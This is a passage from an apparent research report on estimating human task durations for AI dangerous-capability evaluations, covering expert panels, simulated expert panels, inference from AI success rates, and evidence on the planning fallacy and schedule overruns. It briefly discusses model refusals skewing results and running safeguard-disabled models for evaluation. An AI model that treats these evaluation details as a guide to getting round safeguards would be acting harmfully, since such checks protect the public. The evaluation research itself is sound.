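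That answers much of Clemen's objection, although Cooke was testing his own method. On new questions, the performance-weighted panels were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, but they did better overall because their ranges were narrower and so much more informative. That may be a good trade for an everyday engineering decision. For a hazardous task, an assessor might reasonably prefer a wider range that more often contains the true value, because a range that is too narrow could rule out a real danger.

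With only ten seeds, reporting the estimate both ways is probably best. If the two estimates agree, the choice of weights does not matter. If they are as far apart as 24 and 40 hours, the assessor can check which experts received the most weight and whether one or two seeds decided this.

### Can harmless seeds test judgments about hazardous tasks?

Seed questions for a hazardous task must have known answers, and most will come from harmless or sandboxed work. The method assumes that someone who accurately estimates how long those tasks take will also do so for the hazardous one. Hemming and colleagues say that the best guide to an expert's accuracy is past performance on closely related questions, and that age, experience, publications and reputation are poor guides. So the seeds are likely to be useful only if they closely resemble the hazardous task.

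For intrusion tasks, seed questions, whose answers evaluators know or can measure, can often test the knowledge experts need for the real estimates. Predicting how long a baseliner will take to exploit a flaw on a test network requires much of the same knowledge as predicting that step on a real network. Evaluators can choose seeds that match the real task's kinds of software, starting position and tools. They can also draw seeds from real work. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, for example, uses data about real exploits for unpatched flaws and touches on the labour needed to create them. Evaluators would still learn little from the seeds about how well an expert can estimate the delay caused by an alert security team, unless some of the exercises included one.

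Scoring experts is harder for weapons work because they know from experience how long the harmless steps take but may never have done the others. A microbiologist who has grown cells for 20 years will probably do well on seed questions about growing cells. That score could give the microbiologist most of the weight on a step that no one on the panel has attempted. A retired weapons scientist who has not done routine laboratory work for decades might score badly on the same questions, despite being the only person who knows why the hazardous step is slow.

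Seeds also tend to be shorter than the hazardous tasks, because evaluators have few measured times for long tasks. An expert who is well calibrated at two hours may be badly wrong at two months. A low score is therefore easier to interpret than a high one. An expert who gives ranges that are much too narrow for familiar work probably does the same for unfamiliar work, but a good score on familiar work doesn't show that the expert can estimate unfamiliar work well.

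Assessors can make the test more demanding by omitting from the seed descriptions the same kinds of detail that are missing from the hazardous task's description. The score then also reflects how well the experts allow for missing information. The seed answers must be unpublished, because IDEA lets experts consult any source and many first-blood times are online.

Evaluators could safely test whether accuracy at estimating task times carries over from one field to another. They could ask people who know both software and laboratory work to estimate times for software exercises and routine laboratory tasks, then check whether accuracy on one set predicts accuracy on the other. If it does not, an expert's accurate estimates for software tasks are a poor reason to give that expert more weight on a weapons step.

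## Using language models to estimate human time

A panel of experts takes weeks to organise, while a language model can answer the same questions in minutes. Assessors can ask a model how long a person would need for a task, which requires only a written description. They can also have many AI models attempt the task and infer the human time from how often the models succeed. This second method requires a working version of the task and a way to score it, so it can't be used for most weapons work.

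### Asking a model directly

The assessor gives the model the task specification and asks how many hours the task would take a human expert, sometimes adding a few timed tasks as examples. Peters used AI-assisted estimates in his 2025 study of hacking tasks.

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reports a test of whether Anthropic's Claude models can judge how long work takes without AI. Anthropic needed such estimates to work out how much time Claude saves its users. The test used 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects, which had recorded the developers' own estimate and the actual time for each task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received only the task's title and description and had to reply with just a number. In a second run, the prompt also included ten example tasks with their true times.

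| Estimator | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation between logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude, no examples | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude, ten timed examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The rank correlation measures how well the estimates order the tasks by length, and on that measure Anthropic is right that Claude did only slightly worse than the developers. The gap is wider for the times themselves. Squaring the last column gives the share of the variation in log time that each set of estimates accounts for, about 45% for the developers and 21% for Claude without examples. The developers had the advantage of knowing the code and how long similar tasks had taken. Giving Claude ten examples made little difference.

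A correlation does not reveal a consistent error, since an estimator who always gave three times the true time would still score a perfect 1 on both measures. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and most of its estimates were too long. Hazardous tasks that would take weeks are in the range that Claude underestimated, and an estimate that is too short makes an AI model look more likely to succeed than it is.

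Anthropic also varied the wording of the question across 1,800 conversations, and the answers stayed similar, with log correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. This suggests that wording adds little noise, but the estimates could still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

In a later check, reported in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for work that METR's staff had done with an AI coding agent. On average, its estimates were within a factor of two to three of 34 human estimates, with a log correlation of 0.83. But this compares GPT-5 with other estimates, not with measured times. GPT-5 also had a summary of the finished work, including the code changes, and nobody can supply such a summary for a hazardous task.

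Most of GPT-5's answers were longer than the human ones. METR suggests this is partly because its staff specialise in their work and are faster at it than a generic experienced engineer. An assessor who asks a model how long a task would take therefore has to specify who would do it as carefully as when asking a person.

### Panels of simulated experts

A single answer from a model gives little indication of how far to trust it. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tried to get more from a model by giving it five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, to imitate a panel of experts. The simulated experts went through two Delphi rounds, and the model also wrote the summary between rounds. Repeating SaferAI's ransomware study this way with GPT-5.1 cost about $11 and took 11 minutes.

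The true answers to most risk questions are unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz set two tests that any reliable estimator should pass. To test calibration, they hid the published success rates of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks, one at a time, and asked the panel to estimate each from the others. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, estimated and true rates correlated at 0.87 to 0.95. On Cybench, the average error was under 5 percentage points.

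In a test of sensitivity to evidence, removing the descriptions of the agents and the tasks lowered the correlation on Cybench from above 0.85 to around zero or below. The models were probably not just reciting published results, because their errors were about three to four times larger when they had to recall the Cybench rates without any evidence.

These tests show that a simulated panel can use a good set of comparable figures. An equivalent test for durations would give the panel a list of timed tasks and ask it to estimate how long another task of the same kind would take. For a hazardous task, the assessor may not have such a list.

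Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with human ones. In SaferAI's first study, in which panels estimated the probability that an attack would succeed, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from those of one human panel by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. The GPT-5.1 panel must therefore have differed from the other human panel by at least 11.6 points on average, which makes its close match with the first less impressive.

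Agreement was worse for quantities with no upper limit. In the ransomware study, experts estimated how many groups would carry out such attacks, from a baseline of 10 without AI. At the highest level of AI capability, the median answer was 30 from the human panel, 27 from GPT-5.1 and 175 from Claude Opus 4.1. In a study of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, the medians from both simulated panels were about half the human experts' median.

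SaferAI made its own comparison between human experts and experts simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by as much as 70%. The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did, and sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI, although they were told in the prompt that it could do everything the weaker one could.

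Durations, like quantities, have no upper limit, so the results for quantities are probably the better guide to how simulated experts would estimate hours. A fixed correction would not help, because Sonnet's answers were lower than the human panel's and Opus's were higher.

One misunderstanding in the ransomware study could easily happen with durations. The question was about the average ransom across all successful attacks, but the briefing gave the average among victims who pay ($550,000 without AI) and the share of victims who pay (30%). The human experts answered for victims who pay. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel instead multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. In the Opus panel, the fifth started from $550,000, but cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that it was an outlier. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to cover only victims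 who pay, all the simulated experts started close to $550,000. A question about hours could cause the same confusion if it does not specify whether waiting time counts, and a second round might make the confusion worse.

Agreement within a simulated panel is also weak evidence of its accuracy. In the ransomware study, answers from different personas using the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points at first and by only 0.5 after the summary. Answers from the same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4 points. An assessor should therefore use models from several companies and report their first-round answers.

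### Inferring human time from AI success

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, do not ask for an estimate at all. Their method uses item response theory, which exam designers developed to work out the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. Here the students are AI models, and the chance that a model completes a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

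where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best explain a large table of successes and failures. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

The difficulties have no units yet. To convert them into time, Liu and colleagues took 170 METR tasks with known human durations and fitted a straight line:

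ln(human time) = intercept + slope × b

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26. If a hypothetical task of difficulty 0 takes a person 10 minutes, a task of difficulty 2 would take 10 × 2.26², or about 51 minutes, and one of difficulty 3 would take nearly two hours. The assessor can use the same relationship to estimate human time for a task that nobody has timed, as long as enough AI models have attempted it.

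The line accounted for 81% of the variation in log time. Estimates for single tasks can still be far off, because METR's tasks range from seconds to hours and a wide range raises this percentage. If task lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 3 seconds to 8 hours, the typical error for a single task would be about a factor of three. Some of METR's durations are also estimates.

Liu and colleagues then tested the line on tasks they had not used to fit it, including Cybench, where they compared the inferred times with first-blood times. The inferred times were between half and double the first-blood time for 92.3% of tasks, with an R² of 0.45. They left out tasks that no model had solved because the method cannot reliably infer times for them. The test therefore does not show how accurate the method is on the hardest tasks, which may matter most to an assessor.

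The 92.3% is also hard to interpret. A share that high with a modest R² suggests either that most of the tested tasks were similar in length or that a few large errors lowered the R². If the tasks were similar in length, giving the same middling estimate for all of them might have done almost as well.

The other test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software. People had judged how long each repair would take and sorted them into four bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. The inferred times matched these bands better than direct answers from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did. The direct answers were bunched together and hardly separated the longer tasks. Anthropic had found the same bunching with Claude.

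On Cybench, the two models put the tasks in roughly the right order but gave times much longer than those of the fastest team in a competition, which Liu and colleagues used to score the answers. This comparison is unfair because the models were prompted to estimate how long an experienced person working alone would need. A correct estimate could have counted as an overestimate.

Across all these studies, only some of the tests concern durations, and fewer still compare them with recorded times.

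| Test | What the models estimated | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, software tasks | Durations | Tracked working times |
| METR, staff work | Durations | People's estimates |
| Liu and colleagues, Cybench | Durations | First-blood times |
| Liu and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Durations | People's estimates, in four bands |
| Lorenz and Fritz, calibration | AI success rates | Published success rates |
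| Lorenz and Fritz, human panels | Probabilities, counts, money and sea level | Experts' estimates |
| Murray and colleagues | Probabilities, counts and money | Experts' estimates |

None of the tests of simulated panels involved estimating a duration. Murray and colleagues asked a model how long people would need for a set of hacking tasks, but only as one of four ways to rank the tasks by difficulty. A cybersecurity expert then ranked some of the tasks as a check. Ranking is a sensible use of such estimates, given that Claude was better at ordering tasks than at predicting their length.

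### The circularity objection

Suppose most AI models fail a task that nobody has timed, and the BRIDGE line gives an estimated human time of 10 hours. An assessor who then concludes that AI models struggle with 10-hour tasks has learned nothing new, because the estimate was based on the models' failures.

The objection applies whenever someone uses an inferred duration to measure how well AI models perform. The results can be badly wrong if the tasks that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for people. METR's horizons for software are 40 to 100 times longer than its horizons for operating a computer by sight, so models would succeed about as often on a five-minute task that involves operating a computer by sight as on a software task of roughly three to eight hours. A line fitted to software tasks would therefore estimate that the five-minute task takes a person three to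 eight hours.

The opposite error could hide a dangerous improvement. If developers trained their models heavily on hacking, the models would find hacking tasks easier relative to other work. The line would then give those tasks shorter human times, even though people had become no faster. In the earlier example, a fall in difficulty from 2 to 1 would cut the estimate from 51 minutes to 23. An assessor using the new figure would understate the length of the hacking tasks the models could now complete.

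Liu and colleagues also used their method to estimate how fast AI is improving, and found that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months. They presented this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because they used METR's tasks to convert difficulty to hours, although many of the AI results came from other tests.

Evaluators can answer much of the objection with a held-out set of timed tasks. They time people on some tasks, leave those times out of the fit, and check whether the fitted line predicts them. If it does, AI success is a reasonable guide to human time for that kind of work. The held-out tasks need to resemble the target in subject and length, and should include some that are unexpectedly easy or hard for models. Evaluators can build such a set for intrusion in a sandbox, but they cannot build one for the forbidden steps of weapons work,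 and success on timed software tasks would not make up for the missing set.

Even when the line passes this test, its remaining errors will tend to reflect the models' strengths and weaknesses. The line will overestimate the human time for tasks that are unusually hard for AI, which makes the models' success appear to fall more smoothly with human time than it does. Evaluators should therefore calculate a horizon from measured times whenever they have them.

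The objection matters less when the assessor wants to know something other than how well AI performs, such as how many hours of skilled labour an attacker would save. An assessor who only wants to know whether today's models can do the task does not need a duration, because the models have already attempted it as part of the method.

### Refusals and missing estimates

Many AI models refuse requests that look dangerous. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have refused some of the Cybench tasks, even though these were harmless competition exercises. Refusals are likely to be more common for hazardous tasks, so the missing estimates will mostly be for the tasks that matter most. The average estimate for the tasks that models did answer could then be a poor guide to the rest.

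Refusals are a bigger problem when the assessor infers human time from success, because an automatic scoring system may record them as failures. Suppose ten equally able models attempt the 51-minute task from the earlier example, and five would solve it. If two of those five refuse and are scored as failures, only three successes remain. With a equal to 1, the task's difficulty rises from 2 to about 2.85, and the inferred human time doubles to 102 minutes. The assessor should record refusals separately and leave them out of the fit, although leaving them out still biases the result if the models that refuse are the most capable.

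A vaguer description may avoid a refusal, but it gives the model less information for its estimate. A developer can instead run a version of its model with the safeguards switched off, as OpenAI's models ran in AISI's Zero Energy test. For weapons work, that version should run on a system the assessor controls, since even the task description may be hazardous.

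## How far duration estimates miss measured times in ordinary work

Nobody can check the estimated durations that analogues, expert panels and language models produce for hazardous tasks. In ordinary work, somebody usually does the task after estimating it, so researchers can compare the estimated duration with the measured time. The simplest comparison is the overrun ratio, which is the measured time divided by the estimated duration. A ratio of 2 means the task took twice as long as estimated, and a ratio below 1 means the estimate was too long.

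The direction of the error matters as much as its size, because an estimate that is too short exaggerates what an AI model can do, and one that is too long can make a hazardous task look safely out of the model's reach when it is not.

### The planning fallacy

The best-known pattern in this research is the planning fallacy, which Kahneman and Tversky named in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, define it as a confident belief that one's own project will go as planned, even while knowing that most similar projects have run late. An estimate can therefore be too short without being an example of the fallacy, as when someone guesses too low because they have never seen similar work.

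Buehler and colleagues asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses for a best estimate of when they would finish, and for a date assuming that everything went as badly as it possibly could. The best estimates averaged 33.9 days and the worst-case estimates 48.6 days. The students took 55.5 days on average, 1.6 times the average best estimate and 1.1 times the average worst-case estimate. Only 30% finished by their best-estimate date, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date.

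These averages leave out four students who had not finished two semesters later, so the real overrun was larger. The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer than the others usually did (correlation 0.77).

Another of the studies covered tasks that 104 students meant to complete within a week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. Academic tasks took 10.7 days on average instead of the predicted 5.8, and other tasks took 9.2 days instead of 5.0. The students had said they were 70% to 74% sure of finishing on time, but they finished only 37% of the academic tasks and 43% of the others on time.

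The error reversed when students predicted for somebody else. One group predicted when they would finish a computer assignment, and each observer in a second group predicted when a particular student from the first group would finish. The students doing the assignment predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5 days, an overrun ratio of 0.8. The observers were no more accurate overall, missing by 2.7 days on average compared with 1.8 for the students themselves, although that difference could be due to chance.

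Every observer knew the student's deadline and prediction. Some also saw the student's plans, some saw how early the student had usually finished such assignments, and some saw both. Observers who saw the plans but not the past finishing times still predicted 8.0 days, so knowing those times explains little of the observers' caution.

The assignment needed only about an hour of work, and nearly all of the 6.8 days passed before the student started it. The observers were therefore mostly predicting how long someone would put off a small job. An assessor of a hazardous task wants to know the working hours instead, and an observer who expects students to delay their homework may not overestimate how long the homework itself takes.

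### Evidence for the proposed causes

Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people predict by imagining how a task will go, instead of comparing it with similar tasks. Buehler and colleagues tested this by having 78 students think aloud while they predicted when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the project, 3% about possible problems and 7% about past experience. These figures fit the explanation, but students who finished on time were no more likely to have mentioned the past than those who finished late. So few students mentioned it that the study could hardly have detected a difference.

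The experiment with the computer assignment tested this more directly. Some students described how early they had usually finished similar assignments and were told to keep this in mind. This made little difference, as 38% of them finished by the date they predicted, compared with 29% of students without the prompt. Another group also had to write a plausible story, based on their past experience, in which they finished the new assignment at their usual time. Of these students, 60% finished by their predicted date, and their average prediction of 7.0 days matched the average result. This is the doubling that Green and Armstrong reported, and it required students to apply past cases to the new task as well as recall them.

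Even in that group, individual predictions were no more accurate. They still missed by about 1.9 days on average, but overestimates now balanced underestimates. A method that is right only on average is of little use to an assessor estimating a single hazardous task.

People may also explain away their past delays. When students described a time they had finished late and a time a friend had, they gave more temporary and more specific reasons for their own lateness. But they chose which occasions to describe, so they may have picked delays of their own that really were unusual.

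Two simpler explanations for the students' optimism fit the evidence poorly. Students who only wanted to look efficient should have been more careful when they knew that researchers would check their predictions, but the students were just as optimistic then. Their high confidence also suggests that they believed their predictions and weren't just stating hopes.

Wanting to finish quickly can lead people to predict shorter times without making them work faster. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) describes an origami experiment in which some people could earn money by being among the fastest. They predicted shorter times than people who were offered no reward, but took about as long.

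Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005) proposed instead that people do use their memories of earlier tasks, but remember those tasks as shorter than they were. Griffin and Buehler disputed this in a published comment, and Roy and colleagues replied that the memory bias and the planning fallacy could coexist. Recorded times help whether an expert ignores past jobs or misremembers how long they took, but asking the expert to think carefully about those jobs may help only with the first problem.

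### Overruns in professional work

Students' homework is a weak guide to how well professionals estimate. In their book, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen summarise their 2012 research review, *From Origami to Software Development*. In the studies that reported accuracy, predictions missed the actual time by an average of 20% to 30%, counting misses in both directions. Across all the tasks and projects, the review found no general tendency to underestimate or overestimate the time.

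Most of the software data came from small tasks, for which estimates were about right or too long. For projects of at least 100 working hours, the median overrun was about 20%.

The median overrun does not show how large the worst overruns are. Suppose ten projects, each estimated at 100 hours, take 80, 90, 100, 110, 120, 120, 130, 150, 200 and 400 hours. The median overrun is 20%, but the average is 50% because two projects took much longer than estimated. Durations are often skewed in this way. As Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out, a job expected to take two hours can take six hours more than that, but not six hours less.

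Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found that most professions estimated quite accurately on average, and that errors were large mainly where people had little experience of the work. Estimates for a hazardous step that nobody on the panel has performed are therefore more likely to have large errors.

The data on professionals also have several selection problems. People are more likely to start a project if they think it will be quick, and researchers can measure overruns only on projects that somebody started. Competitive bidding makes this worse. Suppose three firms would each need 100 hours for a job, and they estimate 80, 100 and 125 hours. Their estimates are unbiased on a logarithmic scale, but the client hires the cheapest firm, and the job overruns by 25%. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen calculated that, in some typical software competitions with five to ten firms, a firm would need to add about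 15% to its estimate to make up for this effect. Much of the 20% overrun on large projects could therefore come from how clients choose firms.

Other practices make professional estimates look more accurate than they are. Teams can drop features or accept lower quality when they are running late, and slow down when they have time to spare. In one company that rewarded project leaders for accurate predictions, predictions rose and productivity fell until the predictions matched the results. An estimate for a hazardous task has no such influence on anyone who might attempt it, so expecting an average error of 20% to 30% may be too optimistic.

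How far an estimate misses also depends on when it is made. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a report on 31 large road projects in Norway that, on average, cost exactly what their final budgets had allowed. The same projects cost 53% more than the early estimates parliament had used when it decided to build them. These figures are for cost, but early estimates of time are probably also too low, since planners have worked out fewer of the details. An assessor who describes a hazardous task only in outline will probably get an estimate that is too low for the same reason.

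Some low estimates are also dishonest. In one survey of IT professionals, 66% said they had lied in connection with predictions of time or cost. The sample was small and the survey did not establish what the lies were about, so it is a poor basis for a numerical correction. But it is a reason to ask whether an expert, or the organisation paying the expert, would benefit from a particular answer. For example, a company that wants to release a model might prefer long estimates for hazardous tasks.

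### Why short tasks and long tasks differ

The contrast between small software tasks and large projects also appears in other work. Fradera (2011), in *Productivity forecasts depend on whether you focus on work completed*, summarises the pattern: people overestimate the time for small tasks and underestimate it for large ones. Claude made the same error in Anthropic's test on software tasks.

Long projects overrun more partly because they have more room for unexpected problems and forgotten steps. But the same pattern can arise when estimators sensibly keep their estimates close to a typical time. Suppose the tasks in some field typically take 2 hours, and an estimator with limited information about each one moves every estimate towards that figure. On average, a task that really takes 30 minutes might get an estimate of 1 hour, and one that takes 8 hours might get 4. The ratios of actual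 to estimated time would be 0.5 and 2.

Those ratios come from sorting tasks by how long they took. An assessor who has only an estimate needs the ratios for tasks sorted by estimate, which can be different. Among the tasks that this estimator puts at 4 hours, some take 8 hours, but others take less than 4. If the estimator has judged the amount of caution well, the typical task in that group takes 4 hours and the estimate needs no correction. An assessor therefore cannot tell from a study that sorts tasks by measured time whether estimates of long tasks need lengthening.

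The wording of the question can also reverse the pattern. Fradera reports that when Halkjelsvik and colleagues asked how much work people would complete in a fixed time, people expected to be less productive in a long period than in a short one. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik found that software professionals asked how much they could complete in a given number of hours implied much lower estimates for the same work than those asked how long it would take. The number of hours in the question seems to have acted as an anchor. An assessor should therefore ask how long the hazardous task would take rather than how much of it an expert could finish in a day.

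### Experience and the time that other people need

Knowing a task well can make it seem shorter. In one experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, piano players predicted how long they would take to play various tunes. Their predictions were 48% too long for tunes they had recently learned, 11% too long for tunes they knew well and 19% too short for tunes they knew extremely well. A likely reason is that practice joins many small actions into a few large ones, so the player thinks of fewer parts.

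Similarly, in an experiment where people folded paper rabbits, those who had folded only one overestimated how long three more would take, while those who had folded three or nine underestimated it. None had been told how long the earlier rabbits took. In both experiments, people with more experience were more likely to underestimate, but their predictions were still more accurate overall.

In less routine work, experience can lengthen estimates because it reveals steps that a newcomer would miss. Of 35 software companies that bid on the same project, the 17 that had first taken part in a preliminary study of it bid about 70% higher on average than the others. Companies that had done similar projects bid about 60% higher than those that had not. The bids do not show which companies were right, but they suggest that people who know less about a task leave things out. If so, withholding hazardous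 details from a panel will tend to make its estimates too short as well as less precise.

Pamela Hinds (1999) found that people with more expertise were worse at predicting how long novices would need for a complex task, and that techniques meant to stop them underestimating did little good. People of intermediate skill may predict novices' times better. For a hazardous task, a veteran might give a good estimate for another veteran but a much too short one for a capable outsider. The assessor can reduce this risk by also asking for an estimate from someone who recently learned a similar skill.

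Hemming and colleagues' advice to judge experts by their past accuracy seems to hold for durations too. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that closely relevant experience improves time predictions, while years in the field make little or no difference. In a study of software developers, past over-optimism was the best predictor of future over-optimism, although it was far from reliable. These findings give some support to scoring experts on seed questions.

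### Estimated and measured times in AI tests

Tests of AI systems offer a closer comparison, because the person estimating how long a task takes is usually not the person who does it. Where METR had no measured time for a task, Kwa and colleagues based their estimate partly on informal attempts that did not qualify as baselines and partly on measured times for similar tasks. *Think Fast* (2026), which uses the public part of the same task collection, describes the estimates as forecasts by the people who created the tasks.

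A task's creator already knows the solution, much as a maintainer knows the code, and could easily underestimate how long an outsider needs to find it. To allow for uncertainty, *Think Fast* assumes that the true time is between 0.7 and 1.5 times METR's published figure, or 5.6 to 12 hours for a task that METR puts at 8 hours. This range is assumed rather than measured, and it is the same for tasks with several measured times and tasks with none, for which it looks too narrow.

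METR could test its task creators' forecasts by comparing them with measured times on tasks that baseliners have completed. Good agreement would be reassuring, but the forecasts could still be wrong for tasks that nobody finished, which are probably harder to judge.

Researchers rely more on estimates when they apply METR's method to other tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates human times for a mathematics contest that gives entrants 180 minutes for 15 questions. It assumes that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest and spreads the others between them. For OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, it increases the length of human demonstrations by 38% because people completed only 72% of the tasks. METR warns that the trend in horizons is fairly sensitive to such choices.

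The clearest comparison of estimates with measured times uses SWE-bench Verified, whose labels sort its repairs into bands by estimated time. Kwa and colleagues paid contractors to attempt six of the repairs. To compare the measured times with the labels, they represented each band by the geometric mean of its endpoints.

| Label | Value assigned to the band | Tasks attempted | Average measured time | Overrun ratio |
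|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 4 | 32.9 minutes | 8.4 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 2 | 131.6 minutes | 1.1 |

The four short repairs took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so three of them exceeded the top of their band. The ratio of 8.4 is less certain because it depends on the band starting at 1 minute. If the band started at 5 minutes, the assigned value would be 8.7 minutes and the ratio would be 3.8. Six tasks are also too few to establish a typical error.

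A larger problem is that the labels were meant for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, and the contractors who were timed had not. The same lack of familiarity slowed contractors greatly on METR's own repairs, so it could account for the whole gap, and the labels may have been quite accurate for an engineer who knew the code.

This would also explain why the short tasks overran so much more than the long ones, which is the opposite of the usual pattern. If a contractor needs an extra half-hour to understand the code, a 4-minute repair takes more than eight times as long, but a 2-hour repair takes only 1.25 times as long. Such fixed start-up time could also matter for hazardous tasks, because an expert who has a familiar laboratory or network in mind may leave out the time a newcomer would spend getting started.

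An error that changes with task length also distorts comparisons between AI models. Using the labels, Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% horizon of 0.83 minutes for Claude 3 Opus, compared with 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks. For o1, a stronger model, the horizon was 51 minutes using the labels and 39 minutes on METR's tasks. The gap was proportionally larger for Claude 3 Opus because its results depended on the short repairs, where the labels were furthest from the contractors' times. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons appeared to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the labels may be one reason for the faster trend.

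### Forecasting an AI speed-up is a different problem

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reports METR's trial of AI coding tools, is sometimes cited as evidence that developers cannot predict how long their work will take. Sixteen developers worked on 246 issues, such as faults to fix and features to add, in projects they knew well. For each issue, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

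The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. After finishing, they still believed that AI had reduced it by 20%.

This large error is in the ratio of two durations, so it doesn't measure how far off either duration was. Suppose a developer forecasts that an issue will take 2 hours without AI and 1.5 hours with it, when the real times would be 4 hours and 3. Both forecasts are wrong by a factor of two, but the predicted saving of 25% is correct. A developer can also predict one of the durations perfectly and still get the saving badly wrong.

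In the trial, the developers expected work with AI to take 0.76 times as long as work without it, but it took 1.19 times as long, so the forecast ratio was wrong by a factor of about 1.6. This could happen if the forecasts without AI were accurate and work with AI took about 1.6 times as long as forecast, or if the forecasts with AI were accurate and work without AI took about 64% of the forecast time. To find out which forecasts were wrong, a researcher would need more than these ratios and would have to compare the forecast for each issue with the time recorded under the same condition.

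The developers' mistaken belief after the trial is more relevant to estimating durations. They had just done the work and still misjudged whether AI had made it faster. An expert's memory of how long a past job took is therefore a poor substitute for a log, particularly if the expert is also estimating how much a tool or a colleague helped.

In February 2026, METR reported a selection problem in its attempt to repeat the trial. Some developers had declined to take part, or had held back certain tasks, because they did not want to work without AI. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but considered its data too weak to say how much. The update concerns the effect of AI and does not change the evidence on how well people estimate task length.

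### When the estimator will not do the work

The planning fallacy should be weaker when an expert estimates a hazardous task, because someone else would do the work and the expert has no personal plan to believe in or past delays to excuse. Buehler and colleagues found that observers were about four times as likely as the people doing the task to mention possible problems.

Experts will not necessarily overestimate as Buehler's observers did. Those observers allowed too much time for students' delays, which do not count towards working time. Buehler and colleagues expected observers to underestimate whenever a task takes longer than the person's earlier ones. The people who labelled SWE-bench Verified were also observers, and their shortest time estimates were far too low for the contractors who did the work.

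An expert who has spent years on similar procedures can also easily slip from estimating as an observer into imagining doing the hazardous step personally, with their own equipment and skills. The estimate is then a forecast of the expert's own performance, with the errors such forecasts carry, applied to someone who may be much slower. Asking the expert who they imagined doing the work would help detect this.

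Some causes of professional overruns should not affect estimates for hazardous tasks, because no client is choosing the lowest bid and nobody is seeking approval to start the work. But selection bias can return if the assessor asks several experts and relies on the one whose answer seems most reasonable. Missing details, unexpected problems and unfamiliar performers still affect the estimates, mostly by making them too short.

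The table shows how much the overrun ratio depends on the setting. The ratio for the students' tasks compares average times in calendar days, while the other rows use time spent working.

| Setting | Estimator's role | Typical length | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours theses, best estimate | Doing the task | 8 weeks | 1.6 |
| Honours theses, worst-case estimate | Doing the task | 8 weeks | 1.1 |
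| Students' academic tasks | Doing the task | 11 days | 1.8 |
| Students' other tasks | Doing the task | 9 days | 1.8 |
| Computer assignment, no prompt | Doing the task | 7 days | 1.2 |
| Computer assignment, after applying past experience | Doing the task | 7 days | 1.0 |
| Computer assignment | Observer | 7 days | 0.8 |
| Piano tunes, recently learned | Doing the task | One tune | 0.7 |
| Piano tunes, known extremely well | Doing the task | One tune | 1.2 |
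| Small software tasks | Professionals | Under 100 hours | About 1 or lower |
| Large software projects | Professionals | 100 hours or more | 1.2 (median) |
| SWE-bench Verified, shortest band | Observer, assuming a performer who knows the code | 33 minutes | 8.4 (four tasks) |
| SWE-bench Verified, 1 to 4 hours | Observer, assuming a performer who knows the code | 2.2 hours | 1.1 (two tasks) |

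## How far duration estimates have missed for weapons programmes and intrusion work

People carry out some hazardous work, and the dates sometimes become public. Armed forces develop weapons to a schedule, intelligence agencies predict when a rival will test a bomb, and researchers estimate the hours needed for hacking exercises that somebody has already solved. These cases resemble hazardous tasks more closely than student essays or ordinary software projects do. But they are weaker evidence, because most give calendar dates for a large organisation instead of one person's working time, and some have no published measured time.

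### Weapons schedules set by the people doing the work

*Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962), first issued by RAND in 1959, compared early forecasts for American military equipment with what happened. Ten systems had both an early forecast and an actual date for entering service. All ten were late, by 2 years on average and by 5 years in the worst case. They took between 1.1 and 2.5 times as long as forecast, with an average of 1.5.

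An assessor can estimate the planners' original forecast for a system by dividing its delay by one less than its overrun ratio. By this calculation, the worst system was forecast to take 3 years and 4 months but took more than 8 years. Knowing the average error would have helped the planners only partly, because if they had lengthened every forecast by half, the ten systems would still have taken between 0.7 and 1.7 times the corrected forecast.

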